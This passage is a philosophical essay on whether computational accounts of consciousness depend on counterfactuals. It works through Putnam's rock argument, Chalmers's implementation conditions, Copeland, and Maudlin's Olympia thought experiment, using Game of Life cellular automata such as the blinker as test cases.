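# Counterfactual Dependence and Computational Accounts of Consciousness, with Cellular Automata as Test Cases

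## Computation, cellular automata and what would have happened

Computationalism about consciousness is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a silicon chip that performed the same computation as a person's brain would have the same experiences. A system that performs a computation differs from one that merely copies its results in how it would have behaved if its input had been different. Computationalism therefore seems to make present experience depend partly on things that never happen, an awkward consequence that philosophers began to press in the late 1980s. Some philosophers find this absurd and reject computationalism because of it. Others reply that such dependence is an ordinary physical property, like the fragility of a glass that nobody drops. Several of the arguments use cellular automata,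 which are grids of simple identical cells for which one can write down every part and every alternative course of events.

Here, "consciousness" means only that there is, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, something it is like to be a system. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) gives tickles, pains and visual experiences as the plainest examples, and adds that even thinking about the fact that ice consists of water has a certain feel. Intelligence and the meaning of thoughts are separate matters. Maudlin allows that a newly formed, molecule-for-molecule duplicate of someone's brain might be unable to think about ice and water, if thinking about a thing requires some causal history with it. Maudlin's best guess is that being the duplicate would still feel just like being the original.

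### What computationalists claim

A computation in the abstract is a piece of mathematics. One of the simplest machines for describing one is the finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states and a table giving the next state for each combination of state and input. A coin-operated turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push, so its table has four entries. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile and leaves an unlocked one unlocked. A push on an unlocked turnstile lets the customer through and locks it again, while a push on a locked one leaves it locked. A similar table governs a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, which also has an unlimited tape that it can read and rewrite.

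Implementation is the relation a physical system must have to an abstract computation to perform it. Roughly, one pairs the system's physical states with the states in the table and checks that the physical changes follow the table. A steel turnstile with a ratchet implements the four entries, and so does a glass gate with a motor and a chip. Philosophers disagree about what more the pairing needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a family of accounts on which a system implements a computation only if its physical changes match the table on one occasion and would have matched it on others.

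The turnstile shows why someone might require a system to satisfy even the table entries it never uses. Suppose that one day every customer pays before walking through, so nobody pushes against the locked bar and that entry goes unused. Suppose also that the bolt was cracked all along, and slid into place each time but would have given way under a push. The day would have gone exactly as it did, yet the machine would not have been the automaton in the table, because anybody could have walked in without paying. Chalmers (1996) accordingly imposes this requirement in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, in reply to Hilary Putnam's argument that an ordinary rock implements every such automaton.

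Computationalism, in the general form that Chalmers describes, holds that there is some class of automata such that anything implementing one of them has a mind. Maudlin states the claim for particular experiences. For a toothache, there must be some program, some tape contents and some sequence of machine states such that any machine going through that sequence in accordance with the program gives rise to a toothache for as long as the computation lasts. Maudlin says computationalists must also accept that a system can have a toothache only if one can correctly describe it as performing some nontrivial computation. Otherwise a thing with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, and computation would not be essential to consciousness.

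The claim abstracts a long way from the brain. Maudlin compares a computation with a valve lifter in a car engine, an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A valve lifter can be made of many different materials, but it has to be strong enough to lift a valve. A computation has no such mechanical task. The system needs enough distinguishable states, some way of reading and changing its tape, and enough physical structure to make the whole table true of it, so it could be built from water pipes. Maudlin gives no weight to the objection that plumbing cannot have a toothache, because how pulses along neurons produce a toothache is as incomprehensible as how pulses of water could. The objection from unused inputs would apply equally to a computer on a desk, since it doesn't depend on odd materials.

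The view still has many adherents. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* calls it computational functionalism. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says that the view that computational organisation determines consciousness is popular, which is a somewhat stronger claim than sufficiency. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes computational functionalism about the mind as probably the dominant position among computer scientists. Not all of its defenders accept every pairing of physical and abstract states that an observer could devise. In the version presented in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), the organisation that matters for consciousness must belong to the physical system itself, regardless of how anyone labels its states.

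The other thesis in the dispute concerns the physical basis of experience. One thing supervenes on another when the first cannot differ without a difference in the second, as the total of a bill supervenes on the prices of the items. Research on the brain generally assumes that physically identical brains would have identical experiences. Maudlin needs a stronger thesis, which can be called supervenience on activity, that two systems with the same physical activity during a period have the same experience during it. The argument for it starts from the fact that experiences happen at particular times. If Sam has a toothache at 12:05, the natural explanation is that something was happening in Sam's brain at 12:05. Stimulating a particular area of the brain can immediately cause a pain or a visual experience, and recordings of the brain's electrical activity vary with the person's mental activity.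 In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle (1993) attributes supervenience on activity to computationalists generally.

Hardly anybody would dispute that a person's toothache stays the same when an object with no physical effect on the person is placed nearby or taken away. The thesis that experience supervenes on activity becomes contentious when the inert object is a part of the system that would have acted on some other input but does nothing on this one. The turnstile's cracked bolt goes through the same movements all day as a sound bolt would. If turnstiles had experiences, supervenience on activity would imply that the crack makes no difference to them, whereas under Chalmers's requirement the crack determines whether the machine implements the automaton at all.

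### The Game of Life

A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells that all update at the same time, each following the same fixed rule based on its own state and its neighbours' states. Anyone can therefore list its parts and work out what each would have done under other conditions, which nobody can do for a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives the example of a row of pupils in a classroom. A pupil wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates in the adjacent seats is wearing one now. If a single pupil in the middle starts with a hat, an intricate pattern of hats spreads along the row, even though each pupil responds only to the classmates in the adjacent seats.

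The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, and Martin Gardner presented it in *Scientific American* in October 1970. Each cell of a square grid is either on or off ("alive" or "dead") and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on, unchanged if exactly two are, and otherwise off. Rennard observes in *Implementation of logical functions in the Game of Life* that every cell is itself a small finite-state automaton. Its input is the number of live neighbours, from zero to eight, and it has two possible states, so its table has eighteen entries.

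One can build a computer in the Game of Life using gliders. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps in its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal. A larger pattern called a glider gun emits a new glider every thirty steps, which sends a steady stream across the grid. One can read a stream as a row of binary digits, with 1 for a glider and 0 for a gap. When two streams cross at the right place and time, gliders that meet destroy each other. A glider in stream A then gets through only where stream B has a gap, so the surviving stream carries the logical function "A and not B". If A is the unbroken stream from a gun, the result is "not B". Sending that result across a third stream C leaves "C and not (not B)", which is "C and B". With NOT and AND one can construct every other logical function. Berlekamp, Conway and Guy published a proof in 1982 that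 the Game of Life can also store data and move it from place to place under a clock, and so can do whatever a universal Turing machine can. Paul Rendell later built an actual Turing machine on the grid.

The constructions are large. Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, assembled gates of this kind into a circuit that runs the Game of Life inside the Game of Life, and proved with a computer that it works. A bigger moving pattern, the lightweight spaceship, carries the signals. Each simulated cell occupies a block of 3,150 by 3,150 real cells, or nearly ten million. A small loop in the block stores whether the simulated cell is on, adders count its live neighbours, and a train of spaceships circling the block's edge serves as the clock.

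A computationalist cannot easily deny that such a grid could be conscious. Suppose that a computer program could emulate a human brain in enough detail to preserve whatever computation makes the brain conscious. This can be disputed, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* lists the physical Church-Turing thesis as applied to the brain, roughly the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever the brain does, among the contestable foundations of computational functionalism. But people who think that a brain is conscious because of the computation it performs have already granted that there is a computation to perform. Some starting pattern on a large enough grid will perform it too. The grid would be enormous and might take centuries to complete a single thought. But a machine table specifies neither size nor speed, so the computationalist has to accept that the grid would have the experience.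 Some of the later thought experiments begin with such a grid.

### Three cells and a film

A much smaller pattern, which Conway called the blinker, is enough to show the problem. It starts with three cells on in a horizontal row and the rest of the grid off. The middle cell has two live neighbours, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come on. No other cell has three live neighbours, so the rest stay off. After one step the row is vertical, and after another it is horizontal again.

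A film of the grid's first step, played on a screen, shows a horizontal row of three lit squares and then a vertical row of three. Someone who could see only which squares were lit, and when, could not tell the film from the grid.

If the right-hand cell of the three had been off at the start, each of the two remaining cells would have had one live neighbour, so both would have gone off. No cell that was off would have had three live neighbours, so none would have come on, and the grid would have been blank at the next step. (Gardner pointed out in the first column on the game that any pair of live cells vanishes at once, wherever they are placed.) In the film, painting over the right-hand square in the first frame doesn't change the second frame, which still shows a vertical row.

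```
 Three cells on         Right-hand cell removed
 start    next          start    next on grid    next on film
 . . .    . # .         . . .    . . .           . # .
 # # #    . # .         # # .    . . .           . # .
 . . .    . # .         . . .    . . .           . # .
```

The actual run is the sequence of states a system goes through on the input it receives. Nothing enters the grid from outside once it has started, so the starting pattern serves as the input, and the actual run is three in a row followed by three in a column. A recording, or replay, is a process that goes through the states of an earlier run in order, whatever the input. Counterfactual sensitivity is a system's ability to respond correctly to inputs it does not receive. It is full when every component has this ability, as in the grid, and the film has none.

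Most of this ability goes unused while the blinker runs undisturbed. Its middle cell is always on and always has two live neighbours, so it uses only one of the eighteen entries in its table. If a permanently lit lamp replaced this cell, the blinker would go on blinking. The substitution could show only if something disturbed the pattern. For instance, if somebody removed an end cell at the start, a working middle cell would go off, but the lamp would stay on. A whole series of hybrids is therefore possible between the grid and the film, in which some cells follow the rule and others only repeat what they did last time.

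An ordinary film also differs from the grid in what causes each image. The three lit cells on the grid cause the vertical row, but the first image on the screen does not cause the second, because the projector produces both. A computationalist could therefore argue that the film lacks experience because of what does happen in it, without appealing to what would have happened. This is a fair reply to the film example, so critics of computationalism have looked for devices in which the physical activity stays the same and only the unused abilities disappear. Much of the dispute is about whether any device fits that description.

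Suppose the run is a brain emulation having a toothache instead of a blinker turning on its side. If experience supervenes on activity, removing abilities the run never uses leaves the toothache in place. But if computation requires those abilities, removing them ends the computation that was supposed to be enough for the toothache, and the computationalist has to explain what difference its loss could have made. The grid and the film behave differently only when something other than the recorded run happens. The open question is whether that difference can determine if there is experience during the recorded run itself.

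## Putnam's rock and Chalmers's requirement, 1988 to 1996

Computationalists could avoid the difficulty by saying that a computation is just a sequence of states, and that anything going through the sequence performs the computation. The film of the blinker would then perform the same computation as the grid, and it would not matter what either would have done under other conditions. The best-known reason to reject this view comes from an appendix to Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988). In the 1960s Putnam had helped found the view that a mind is a kind of automaton. In the appendix he offers a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning any object exposed to its surroundings, realises every finite-state automaton without inputs.

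### A counter and a rock

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, simplifies the proof by starting with a counter, such as a car's milometer. The automaton cycles through three states, q1, q2 and q3, in order, like a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second. Over six seconds the counter passes through six readings, c1 to c6. q1 then stands for "c1 or c4", q2 for "c2 or c5" and q3 for "c3 or c6".

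```
 second       1    2    3    4    5    6
 counter      c1   c2   c3   c4   c5   c6
 automaton    q1   q2   q3   q1   q2   q3
```

Whenever the counter is in a state labelled q1, it next enters one labelled q2, then one labelled q3, and then returns to one labelled q1 if the six seconds aren't over. If computing only requires going through the right sequence of states, the counter runs the automaton.

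This works because the counter never shows the same reading twice, so each reading can take whatever label the automaton requires at that moment. If c1 had come up again in the fifth second, it would have needed the label q2 as well as q1. With different labels, the same counter will run any other automaton without inputs. Putnam's example alternates between two states for seven minutes.

Putnam argues that an ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times, because it receives gravitational and electromagnetic radiation from some natural clock. Signals from several sources might occasionally cancel out, but Chalmers accepts the claim for the sake of argument, since a proof covering only objects that never repeat a state would be nearly as damaging as one covering every ordinary object.

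Suppose an automaton has a toothache when it runs for a minute on certain inputs. With the inputs fixed, the run is a single list of states. Anyone with the list could match its entries, in order, to the successive states of a rock. If a mind were only a sequence of states, the rock would have had a toothache for that minute, and under another labelling it would have been tasting coffee. The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that a wall, under the right description, was running the word processor WordStar. Chalmers describes a choice between accepting an extreme panpsychism, on which rocks have minds like ours, and giving up the claim that computation is sufficient for a mind, as Putnam did.

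Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "c1 or c4" is not a real state of anything. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural states would have to be objective too, and he doubts that any such line could support the objection.

### What the rock would have done

In *On Implementing a Computation* (1994), and at greater length in his 1996 paper, Chalmers answers that Putnam's labels only record what happened. An entry in a machine table means that if the system were in one state, it would go into the next, however it had reached the first. Chalmers calls this a strong conditional. The idea predates him; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ned Block in 1978 among those who hold a counterfactual account of computation. Chrisley replied to Putnam at about the same time as Chalmers, in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*.

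The rock fails the test even for the transitions it goes through. The encyclopedia describes a rock warming in the morning sun, whose rising temperatures someone has labelled 0, 1, 0, 1. If the rock had been at the first of those temperatures in the evening, it would have cooled. Putnam had argued that each state of the system determines the next, because a mathematically omniscient being could work out the next state from the present one. But this being also knows what the conditions at the rock's boundary will be throughout the next interval. Chalmers objects that the being isn't entitled to that information, because the present state is supposed to bring about the next one without it.

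The rock also fails on table entries that the run never uses, as the turnstile with the cracked bolt did. If the table has an entry from C to D, but C did not occur during the seven minutes, no state of the rock is labeled C. Putnam has reproduced a trace, the list of states from one run, but the automaton also includes all the possible runs that did not take place.

Putnam had considered a different complaint, about the counterfactual "if the system had not been in A, it would not have gone into B." On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis, the truth of such a statement depends on which imaginary situation most resembles the actual one, and Putnam thought this too vague to rely on. Chalmers's conditionals don't need that comparison because they cover all situations in which the system is in A, or perhaps most of them, much as a law of gravity covers all pairs of masses.

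### Clocks, dials and notebooks

Chalmers then shows that a rock can probably meet this requirement. A counter is already reliable, since c1 leads to c2 whenever it occurs. It lacks only states to match the table's unused entries, and a dial can supply those. Suppose the three-state automaton has a fourth state, q4, which leads only to itself, as if the wheel had jammed, and suppose the counter has a dial with two settings. At setting 1 the counter's readings keep their earlier labels, and at setting 2 every reading is labeled q4. The dial stays at 1 throughout the run, but had it been at 2, the system would have been in q4 and stayed there. So every entry in the table is true of the device, including the one for q4.

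The same method works for any automaton without inputs, given enough dial settings and a clock that does not run down. Chalmers thinks most physical objects contain something that would serve as the clock, perhaps a pattern of radioactive decay, and marks on a rock can serve as the dial. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each of their states has a single successor, so they can only follow a fixed path until it ends in a loop. Unlike a wind-up toy or a videotape of a person's life, a person would have functioned differently if things in the world had gone slightly differently.

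Adding inputs to an automaton rules out a bare counter as an implementation, but not a notebook that records the inputs. Alan Turing's example of an automaton with inputs is a wheel with three positions and a brake. The wheel moves to its next position when the brake is off and stays where it is when the brake is on. A bare counter doesn't implement the wheel, because it would have kept counting whatever anybody did with the brake. Now suppose someone writes down each position of the brake in a notebook. If the wheel starts at q1 and the notebook reads "off, off, on, off", the wheel would have gone to q2, then q3, stayed at q3, and returned to q1, so a notebook containing that list is labeled q1. Every possible list gets a label in the same way. Whichever word is added next, the notebook's new state then has the label that the wheel's transition table requires. The notebook therefore implements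 the wheel, apart from a lamp that comes on at one of the three positions, but only because whoever assigned the labels worked out where the wheel would be after each list.

Chalmers calls such a record an input memory, and proves that any object with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton whose outputs it matches. It follows that a device that outputs zero for every number it receives, if given an input memory and a dial, implements an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. It also follows that, if minds depended on automata of this sort, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would have to be mentally alike, provided that each carried a video camera and a dial.

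### Nine cells

The notebook meets the requirement because a state of a finite-state automaton has no parts, so the label q1 can be assigned to any set of physical conditions, however scattered. Chalmers therefore proposes that the automata relevant to minds are combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of component states. Each component has its own rule, which determines its next state from the current component states and any inputs. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the conditionals must hold for every combination of component states.

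A cellular automaton needs almost no translation to be described as a combinatorial-state automaton, since its cells are the components. For example, the Game of Life can run a blinker on a three-by-three grid with everything outside it permanently off. The nine cells can each be on or off, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns. The rule assigns each pattern a successor, so a device has to satisfy 512 conditionals to implement the grid. The blinker alternates between two of the patterns and never uses the conditionals for the other 510.

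Nine counters, one in place of each cell, cannot pass this test. They can all start at c1 and, with suitable labels, go through the blinker's sequence. The counter for the right-hand cell has c1 labelled "on" and c2 "off", while the one for the cell above the middle has c1 labelled "off" and c2 "on". If the right-hand counter had started at c2, the rule would require the whole grid to go blank. But the counter above the middle would still have moved from c1 to c2, or from "off" to "on", because its neighbours do not affect it. If we changed the labels to fit this case, they would no longer fit the run that took place.

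The requirement of separate regions is essential because without it, one could treat each of the 512 patterns as an indivisible state, and a clock and a dial with 512 settings would satisfy all the conditionals. Chalmers concedes that the requirement may be too strict as it stands, because computers with virtual memory move the contents of a component from place to place.

Chalmers considers an automaton with a thousand components, each with ten possible values. It has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditionals, each specifying one successor out of at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy them all at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The same calculation for the nine cells gives about one in 10¹³⁸⁷. These figures shouldn't be taken as literal probabilities, because they treat each successor as if it were chosen at random, and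 real objects obey laws. Even so, they make it very hard to believe that a wall satisfies such a table by accident.

Building a device that satisfies the table is much easier, because each cell responds only to its own state and those of its neighbours. In such cases, Chalmers allows one to state the conditionals cell by cell. A ten-by-ten grid has more than 10³⁰ possible patterns but needs only 34,880 of these local conditionals, and a builder who can make one working cell can repeat it to make all hundred.

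The requirement also rules out devices with small defects, such as a permanently lit lamp in place of the blinker's middle cell. The 256 patterns in which the middle cell is off can no longer occur. In 172 of the other 256, the cell should go off at the next step, but the lamp stays lit. The device therefore satisfies only 84 of the 512 conditionals. These include both of the conditionals that the blinker uses, but by Chalmers's definition the device still does not implement the grid.

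Chalmers has a positive reason for accepting this, besides wanting to avoid the conclusion that rocks have minds. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012, he argues that a mind depends on the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts, and that a table of conditionals for every component describes exactly that pattern.

The definition still admits some false implementations. Suppose that at every step each component recorded the complete contents of all the components. One could then label the system's states at will, even for combinations that never arose. But a system with three components would triple in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks that no physically possible system could work like this, but he would still like a definition that excluded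 it, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. He leaves the details open. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, raises a more serious objection, that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very like the ones Chalmers introduced these automata to avoid. An undisturbed grid of cells is an automaton of that kind. If Brown is right, requiring separate regions does less to rule out trivial implementations of the grid than the nine counters suggest.

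### Copeland's conditions and the solar system

Jack Copeland's *What is Computation?*, published in the same volume of *Synthese* as Chalmers's paper, addresses the problem using Searle's example of a wall that runs WordStar. As Scheutz (1998) sets out the reasoning in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, someone first has to run WordStar on a real computer, record its register contents at each step, and pair the records with successive states of the wall. Copeland objects that all the computing took place in the real computer, that the labels work only for the recorded interval, and that they imply nothing true about what the computer would have done under other conditions.

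On Copeland's account, a thing computes only if it has an architecture (a set of parts that can carry out certain basic operations) and an algorithm for that architecture. The labelling that pairs its parts with the formal description must also be "honest", which means that it was not concocted after the event and that it yields the right counterfactuals about the machine's behaviour. Copeland holds that either condition on the labelling is enough to rule out the wall as a case of computation.

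Scheutz disagrees, and constructs a labelling under which any ordinary open system counts as a finite-state automaton with inputs. The labelling covers only one string of inputs, so Scheutz says the counterfactual condition is vacuously satisfied. This seems wrong, because Copeland's condition concerns the inputs that did not arrive, and a labelling that does not extend to them fails it. Scheutz has a better point that real machines do not satisfy every counterfactual either, since a PC stops working properly in a strong magnetic field. Chalmers had allowed for an exception in extraordinary circumstances, but it would require specifying which circumstances are extraordinary.

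Campbell and Yang use cellular automata to make a stronger challenge in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* Copeland had thought it ludicrous to suppose that the planets form a machine with registers, and invited anyone who believed that the solar system computes to describe its architecture and algorithm. Campbell and Yang start from the simplest cellular automata, rings of cells in which each cell is 0 or 1 and responds only to itself and its two neighbors. They then let each cell's rule depend on the entire ring, and mark one cell with a permanent asterisk so that the rules can refer to the other cells by their distance from it.

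The ring can then represent the Earth's position. Three cells give the horizontal position as a binary number. The first digit records which half of the range the Earth is in, the second records which half of that half, and so on. Three more cells give the vertical position. Suppose the six cells read 110000 now and the Earth's position a moment later corresponds to 011000. Six rules, one for each cell, will take the ring from the first pattern to the second. One can write rules for all the other patterns in the same way, and add cells for velocities, masses and other bodies, and for as many binary digits as one likes.

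Campbell and Yang say the labelling meets both of Copeland's tests for honesty. Astronomers can predict the planets' motions, so one can write the rules in advance. And if God rearranged the planets, the ring with the corresponding new pattern would still match their motions. Copeland might answer that someone could have programmed the ring, but not the solar system, to play chess. Campbell and Yang reply that one can count the rules as part of the architecture, like a program wired permanently into a chip.

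The argument is open to question because the rules hold only approximately. However many digits the ring has, two solar systems can agree on all of them, differ slightly in what the digits leave out, and disagree on a digit a moment later. The construction would also fail Chalmers's test as an implementation of this ring, because three of the cells correspond to three digits of a single planet's position rather than to three separate regions. But it shows that requiring only an architecture and an algorithm excludes very little, since one can describe an architecture simple enough for almost anything to have it.

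Campbell and Yang conclude that the counterfactual account should be accepted without Copeland's additions. This implies that every deterministic physical system computes something, which they think is harmless because the solar system does not compute what a brain computes. Chalmers similarly says that digestion implements some computation but isn't digestion because of it. For those who still want to deny that rocks compute, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter 2024 proposal by Anderson and Piccinini. They add the condition that someone who knows a system's exact physical state must know no more about the course of the computation than someone who knows only its formal state. Bishop's counter fails this condition, because anyone who reads c4 can tell that the automaton is on its second time round, which they could not tell from q1.

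In a footnote to the 1996 paper, Chalmers mentions Maudlin's doubts about whether such conditionals are relevant to experience. Maudlin held that blocking a connection in a part of the system that was doing nothing at the time could not change or remove the system's experience. Chalmers left the argument for separate treatment.

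## Maudlin's idle machinery and Marchal's film, 1988 to 1993

Most of the conditionals that Chalmers requires of an implementation concern events that never happen on the actual run. Maudlin had asked in 1989 how much of a machine could stay idle while it satisfied conditionals like these. If some program produces a toothache when a machine runs it on some tape, how little could a machine do and still have the toothache?

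On Maudlin's account, a machine must meet three conditions to run a program. It has to pass through the right sequence of states. Its read/write head has to visit the right tape locations in the right order and make the right changes to them. The rest of the machine table, which covers what the machine would do in other circumstances, also has to be true of it. Maudlin argues that supporting these alternatives takes almost no activity, even though they multiply at every step.

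Maudlin requires the machine's states to be physically meaningful and the changes between them to be physical activities. This rules out tricks such as calling a rock's sitting on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 one state and its sitting there for the following minute another, so that the rock changes state without changing at all. Each tape location must be a separate object that holds a 0 or a 1 because of its own condition, and the definition of the machine's state must not mention the tape.

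Maudlin also doesn't want the argument to depend on how strange or slow a machine is, and he doesn't accept John Searle's Chinese room argument. In Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by shuffling cards according to rules, and Searle infers that nothing there understands Chinese. Maudlin says that if the man followed the rules of a toothache program instead, nobody would expect the man's own tooth to hurt, and any toothache would belong to a separate mind.

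### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara that already runs the toothache program. He imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one binary digit by being full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes to it by filling it or opening its drain.

Maudlin can rearrange the tape without affecting the computation. He can put the troughs in any order, as long as Klara has a map of their new positions. He can also make two troughs serve as a single tape location by joining them with a pipe, so that filling or draining one does the same to the other. He uses these methods to lay the troughs out in the order in which Klara visits them on the toothache run. Wherever Klara would have gone back to an earlier trough, it now finds another trough connected to the earlier one. On this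 one run, Klara's head therefore moves one trough to the right at every step, though Klara still uses the map to find each trough.

A far simpler machine can make the same movement. Olympia, which Maudlin names after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, is at first only an arm that travels along the row with a running hose. If the run requires an empty trough at some point, the arm knocks against a rod that opens the drain. If it requires a full one, the hose fills it. If the trough should stay as it is, a barrier keeps the water out. The builder knows the run in advance and has set up the rods and barriers to suit it. Here is how such a run might begin, with a pipe joining the fourth trough to the first:

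```
 step                      0         1         2        3
 trough                    A         B         C        A (by pipe)
 water when arm arrives    full      full      empty    empty
 what the arm does         empties   nothing   fills    fills
```

The arm makes the right changes in the right order, but it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. In this respect it resembles the film of the blinker. Maudlin says that if the arm computes anything, it computes a constant function, which gives the same output for every input. The arrangement of water and hoses is therefore not processing any information, and a computationalist should deny that the arm has a toothache.

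Maudlin then supplies what is missing by adding a float to each trough. A latch holds the float at the water level expected when the arm arrives, and opens only as the arm gets there. In the example, the float at the fourth trough is down from the beginning, although that trough stays full until the arm drains A. On the toothache run, the water is always at the expected level when each latch opens, so no float moves.

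A complete copy of Klara stands beside each trough, stopped in the state that Klara would have reached by that step. A block of wood between the gears holds the copy still, and a slack chain connects the block to the float. If the water is not at the expected level, the float rises or falls and pulls out the block. The copy then continues the program from that point, and another chain stops the arm. One more copy stands at the end of the row to continue after the arm has finished. On the toothache run, all these copies are idle parts, components that do nothing on the actual run but would act on some other input.

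Olympia counts as being in a given state of the program if a released copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough for that step. Under this definition, Olympia satisfies the whole machine table. On the toothache tape, Olympia goes through the right states, and on any other tape, a copy of Klara takes over at the point where the arm would have gone wrong.

One can build a small Olympia for the blinker from nine lamps, which represent the three-by-three grid, and a timer that alternates them between the blinker's two patterns. Just before each change, sensors check whether the lamps show the recorded pattern. If they don't, the sensors disconnect the timer and start a small computer, which reads the lamps and sets them by Conway's rule from then on. The next pattern will be correct whichever of the 512 patterns someone gives the lamps, and each cell has its own lamp.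 The device therefore meets the requirement that the nine counters failed to meet, even though nothing in it applies Conway's rule while the blinker runs undisturbed. Chalmers tentatively suggests that one uniform mechanism should lie behind every transition, which might exclude the device.

### The contradiction

Maudlin's argument depends on four premises.

1. Experience supervenes on activity.
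2. There is a program and a tape such that any machine has a toothache while it runs that program on that tape.
3. Nothing has a toothache unless one can correctly describe it as performing some nontrivial computation.
4. A machine runs a program if it goes through the program's states and the whole machine table is true of it, including the entries it doesn't use, and not otherwise.

Suppose Olympia runs on the toothache tape with all its chains working. It satisfies the whole machine table, so it is running the program and has a toothache. Only the arm, the water and the latches move. Now suppose the arm makes the same journey with the copies of Klara disconnected. The same things move in the same way, so if experience supervenes on activity, Olympia must have a toothache this time too. But without the copies it performs no nontrivial computation, so it can't have a toothache.

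Maudlin calls the first three premises an inconsistent triad, and treats the counterfactual requirement as part of what it means to run a program. The requirement should be a separate premise because a computationalist could reject it, as Barnes later did in effect.

Maudlin thinks computationalists cannot give up the second premise, which is their own view, and would have little reason to hold it if they gave up the third. So their best hope is to question supervenience on activity, or whether it applies to this case.

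They might say that connecting the copies changes the arm's activity, just because different things would have happened on other tapes. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine, which he owes to Kevin Kelly. A ball that starts from the same place at the same speed always takes the same path. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the path and its physical explanation stay the same. The only difference is what would have happened to a ball with a different start. Maudlin adds that counting this as a change in activity makes the supervenience thesis empty. Even a dualist could accept the thesis, by declaring that any difference in the soul is automatically a difference in physical activity.

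Disconnecting so much clockwork might disturb the arm, so Maudlin describes two smaller changes. In one, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the stopped gears of each copy, touching nothing. If the wooden block came out, the gears would jam on the metal. The block never comes out on the toothache tape, but the table is no longer true of Olympia, so the computationalist has to say that the toothache has gone. In the other, the chains rust while Olympia runs the same tape again and again, until they are so weak that they would snap instead of pulling out the blocks. The arm still travels down the row as before, but the computationalist has to say that the toothaches stop once the chains are that weak.

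Giving up supervenience on activity would remove the contradiction, but Maudlin thinks the role of the piece of metal would be as mysterious as ever. He also thinks the move would isolate computationalists from the study of the brain. Suppose researchers recorded the firing of every neuron in a person's brain on two occasions, and the recordings matched exactly. They would infer that the person had the same experience both times. A computationalist would have to ask whether, between the recordings, someone had cut a connection among neurons that fired in neither. If so, the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second.

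This example is weaker than Olympia. A brain with one connection cut still runs an extremely complicated program, and a computationalist can say that this program produces the same experience as the original. That reply isn't available for Olympia, because nothing complicated remains once the chains have rusted.

Maudlin has a better point about an argument that computationalists themselves use. They ask people to imagine replacing someone's neurons, one after another, with silicon devices that pass on the same signals, and they argue that the change of material should make no difference to experience. This argument is appealing because people think experience depends on the brain's activity. Yet replacing neurons with silicon changes that activity physically, whereas adding the pieces of metal to Olympia does not change hers. Colin Klein later tried to reconcile computationalism with the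 view that experience supervenes on activity, but Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, considers the attempt a failure.

Maudlin gives up the second premise. He concludes that running a particular program is never sufficient for a toothache or any other form of mentality. He says it may still be necessary, but then the system's physical activity must directly support the counterfactuals, as he thinks it does in a brain. He also allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, because its parts would still act on one another by sending pulses. In Olympia, a slack chain links a float to a copy of Klara, and no pulse passes along it, whether the chain is sound or rusted. Unlike a rusted chain, a sound one carries information about the water, in the sense that it would have moved if the level had been different.

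Jacques Mallah (1999), in a mailing-list message, found it surprising that Maudlin could see this and still hold that consciousness needs more activity than transmitting information does. A computer processes information, and the lack of a 1 in it means a 0. This is fair for any one wire, but a working computer also has many signals that do arrive and determine what it does next, whereas every chain in Olympia stays slack throughout the run.

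Maudlin extends the argument to intelligence, though he admits that intelligence looks more like a disposition than a toothache does. If Olympia were solving a problem, shifting the pieces of metal by a few centimetres would determine whether it did so intelligently or stupidly. Maudlin finds this absurd too. This conclusion seems easier to accept than the one about toothache, because people already judge whether an answer was intelligent partly by how the person would have handled other questions, but they don't judge whether a tooth hurts that way.

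### Barnes on causes and Hardcastle on multiplication

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, denies that Olympia computes in the required sense. He argues that the input to a computation must be an active cause of the computational activity, and that in Olympia it is not. When Klara reads a trough, the water level moves the float and so helps determine which gears turn next. Olympia's arm moves on to the next trough unless a chain stops it.

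The water in Olympia arguably has some effect, but a very modest one. When the latch opens over a full trough, the water holds up the float, which would otherwise fall and stop the arm. The water thus only prevents an interruption, and an empty trough contributes even less. If "active cause" means something that helps to produce the next movement, Barnes seems to be right about Olympia. The timer that drives the nine lamps is an even clearer case, since it lights the column whether or not the row has just been lit, unless a sensor disconnects it.

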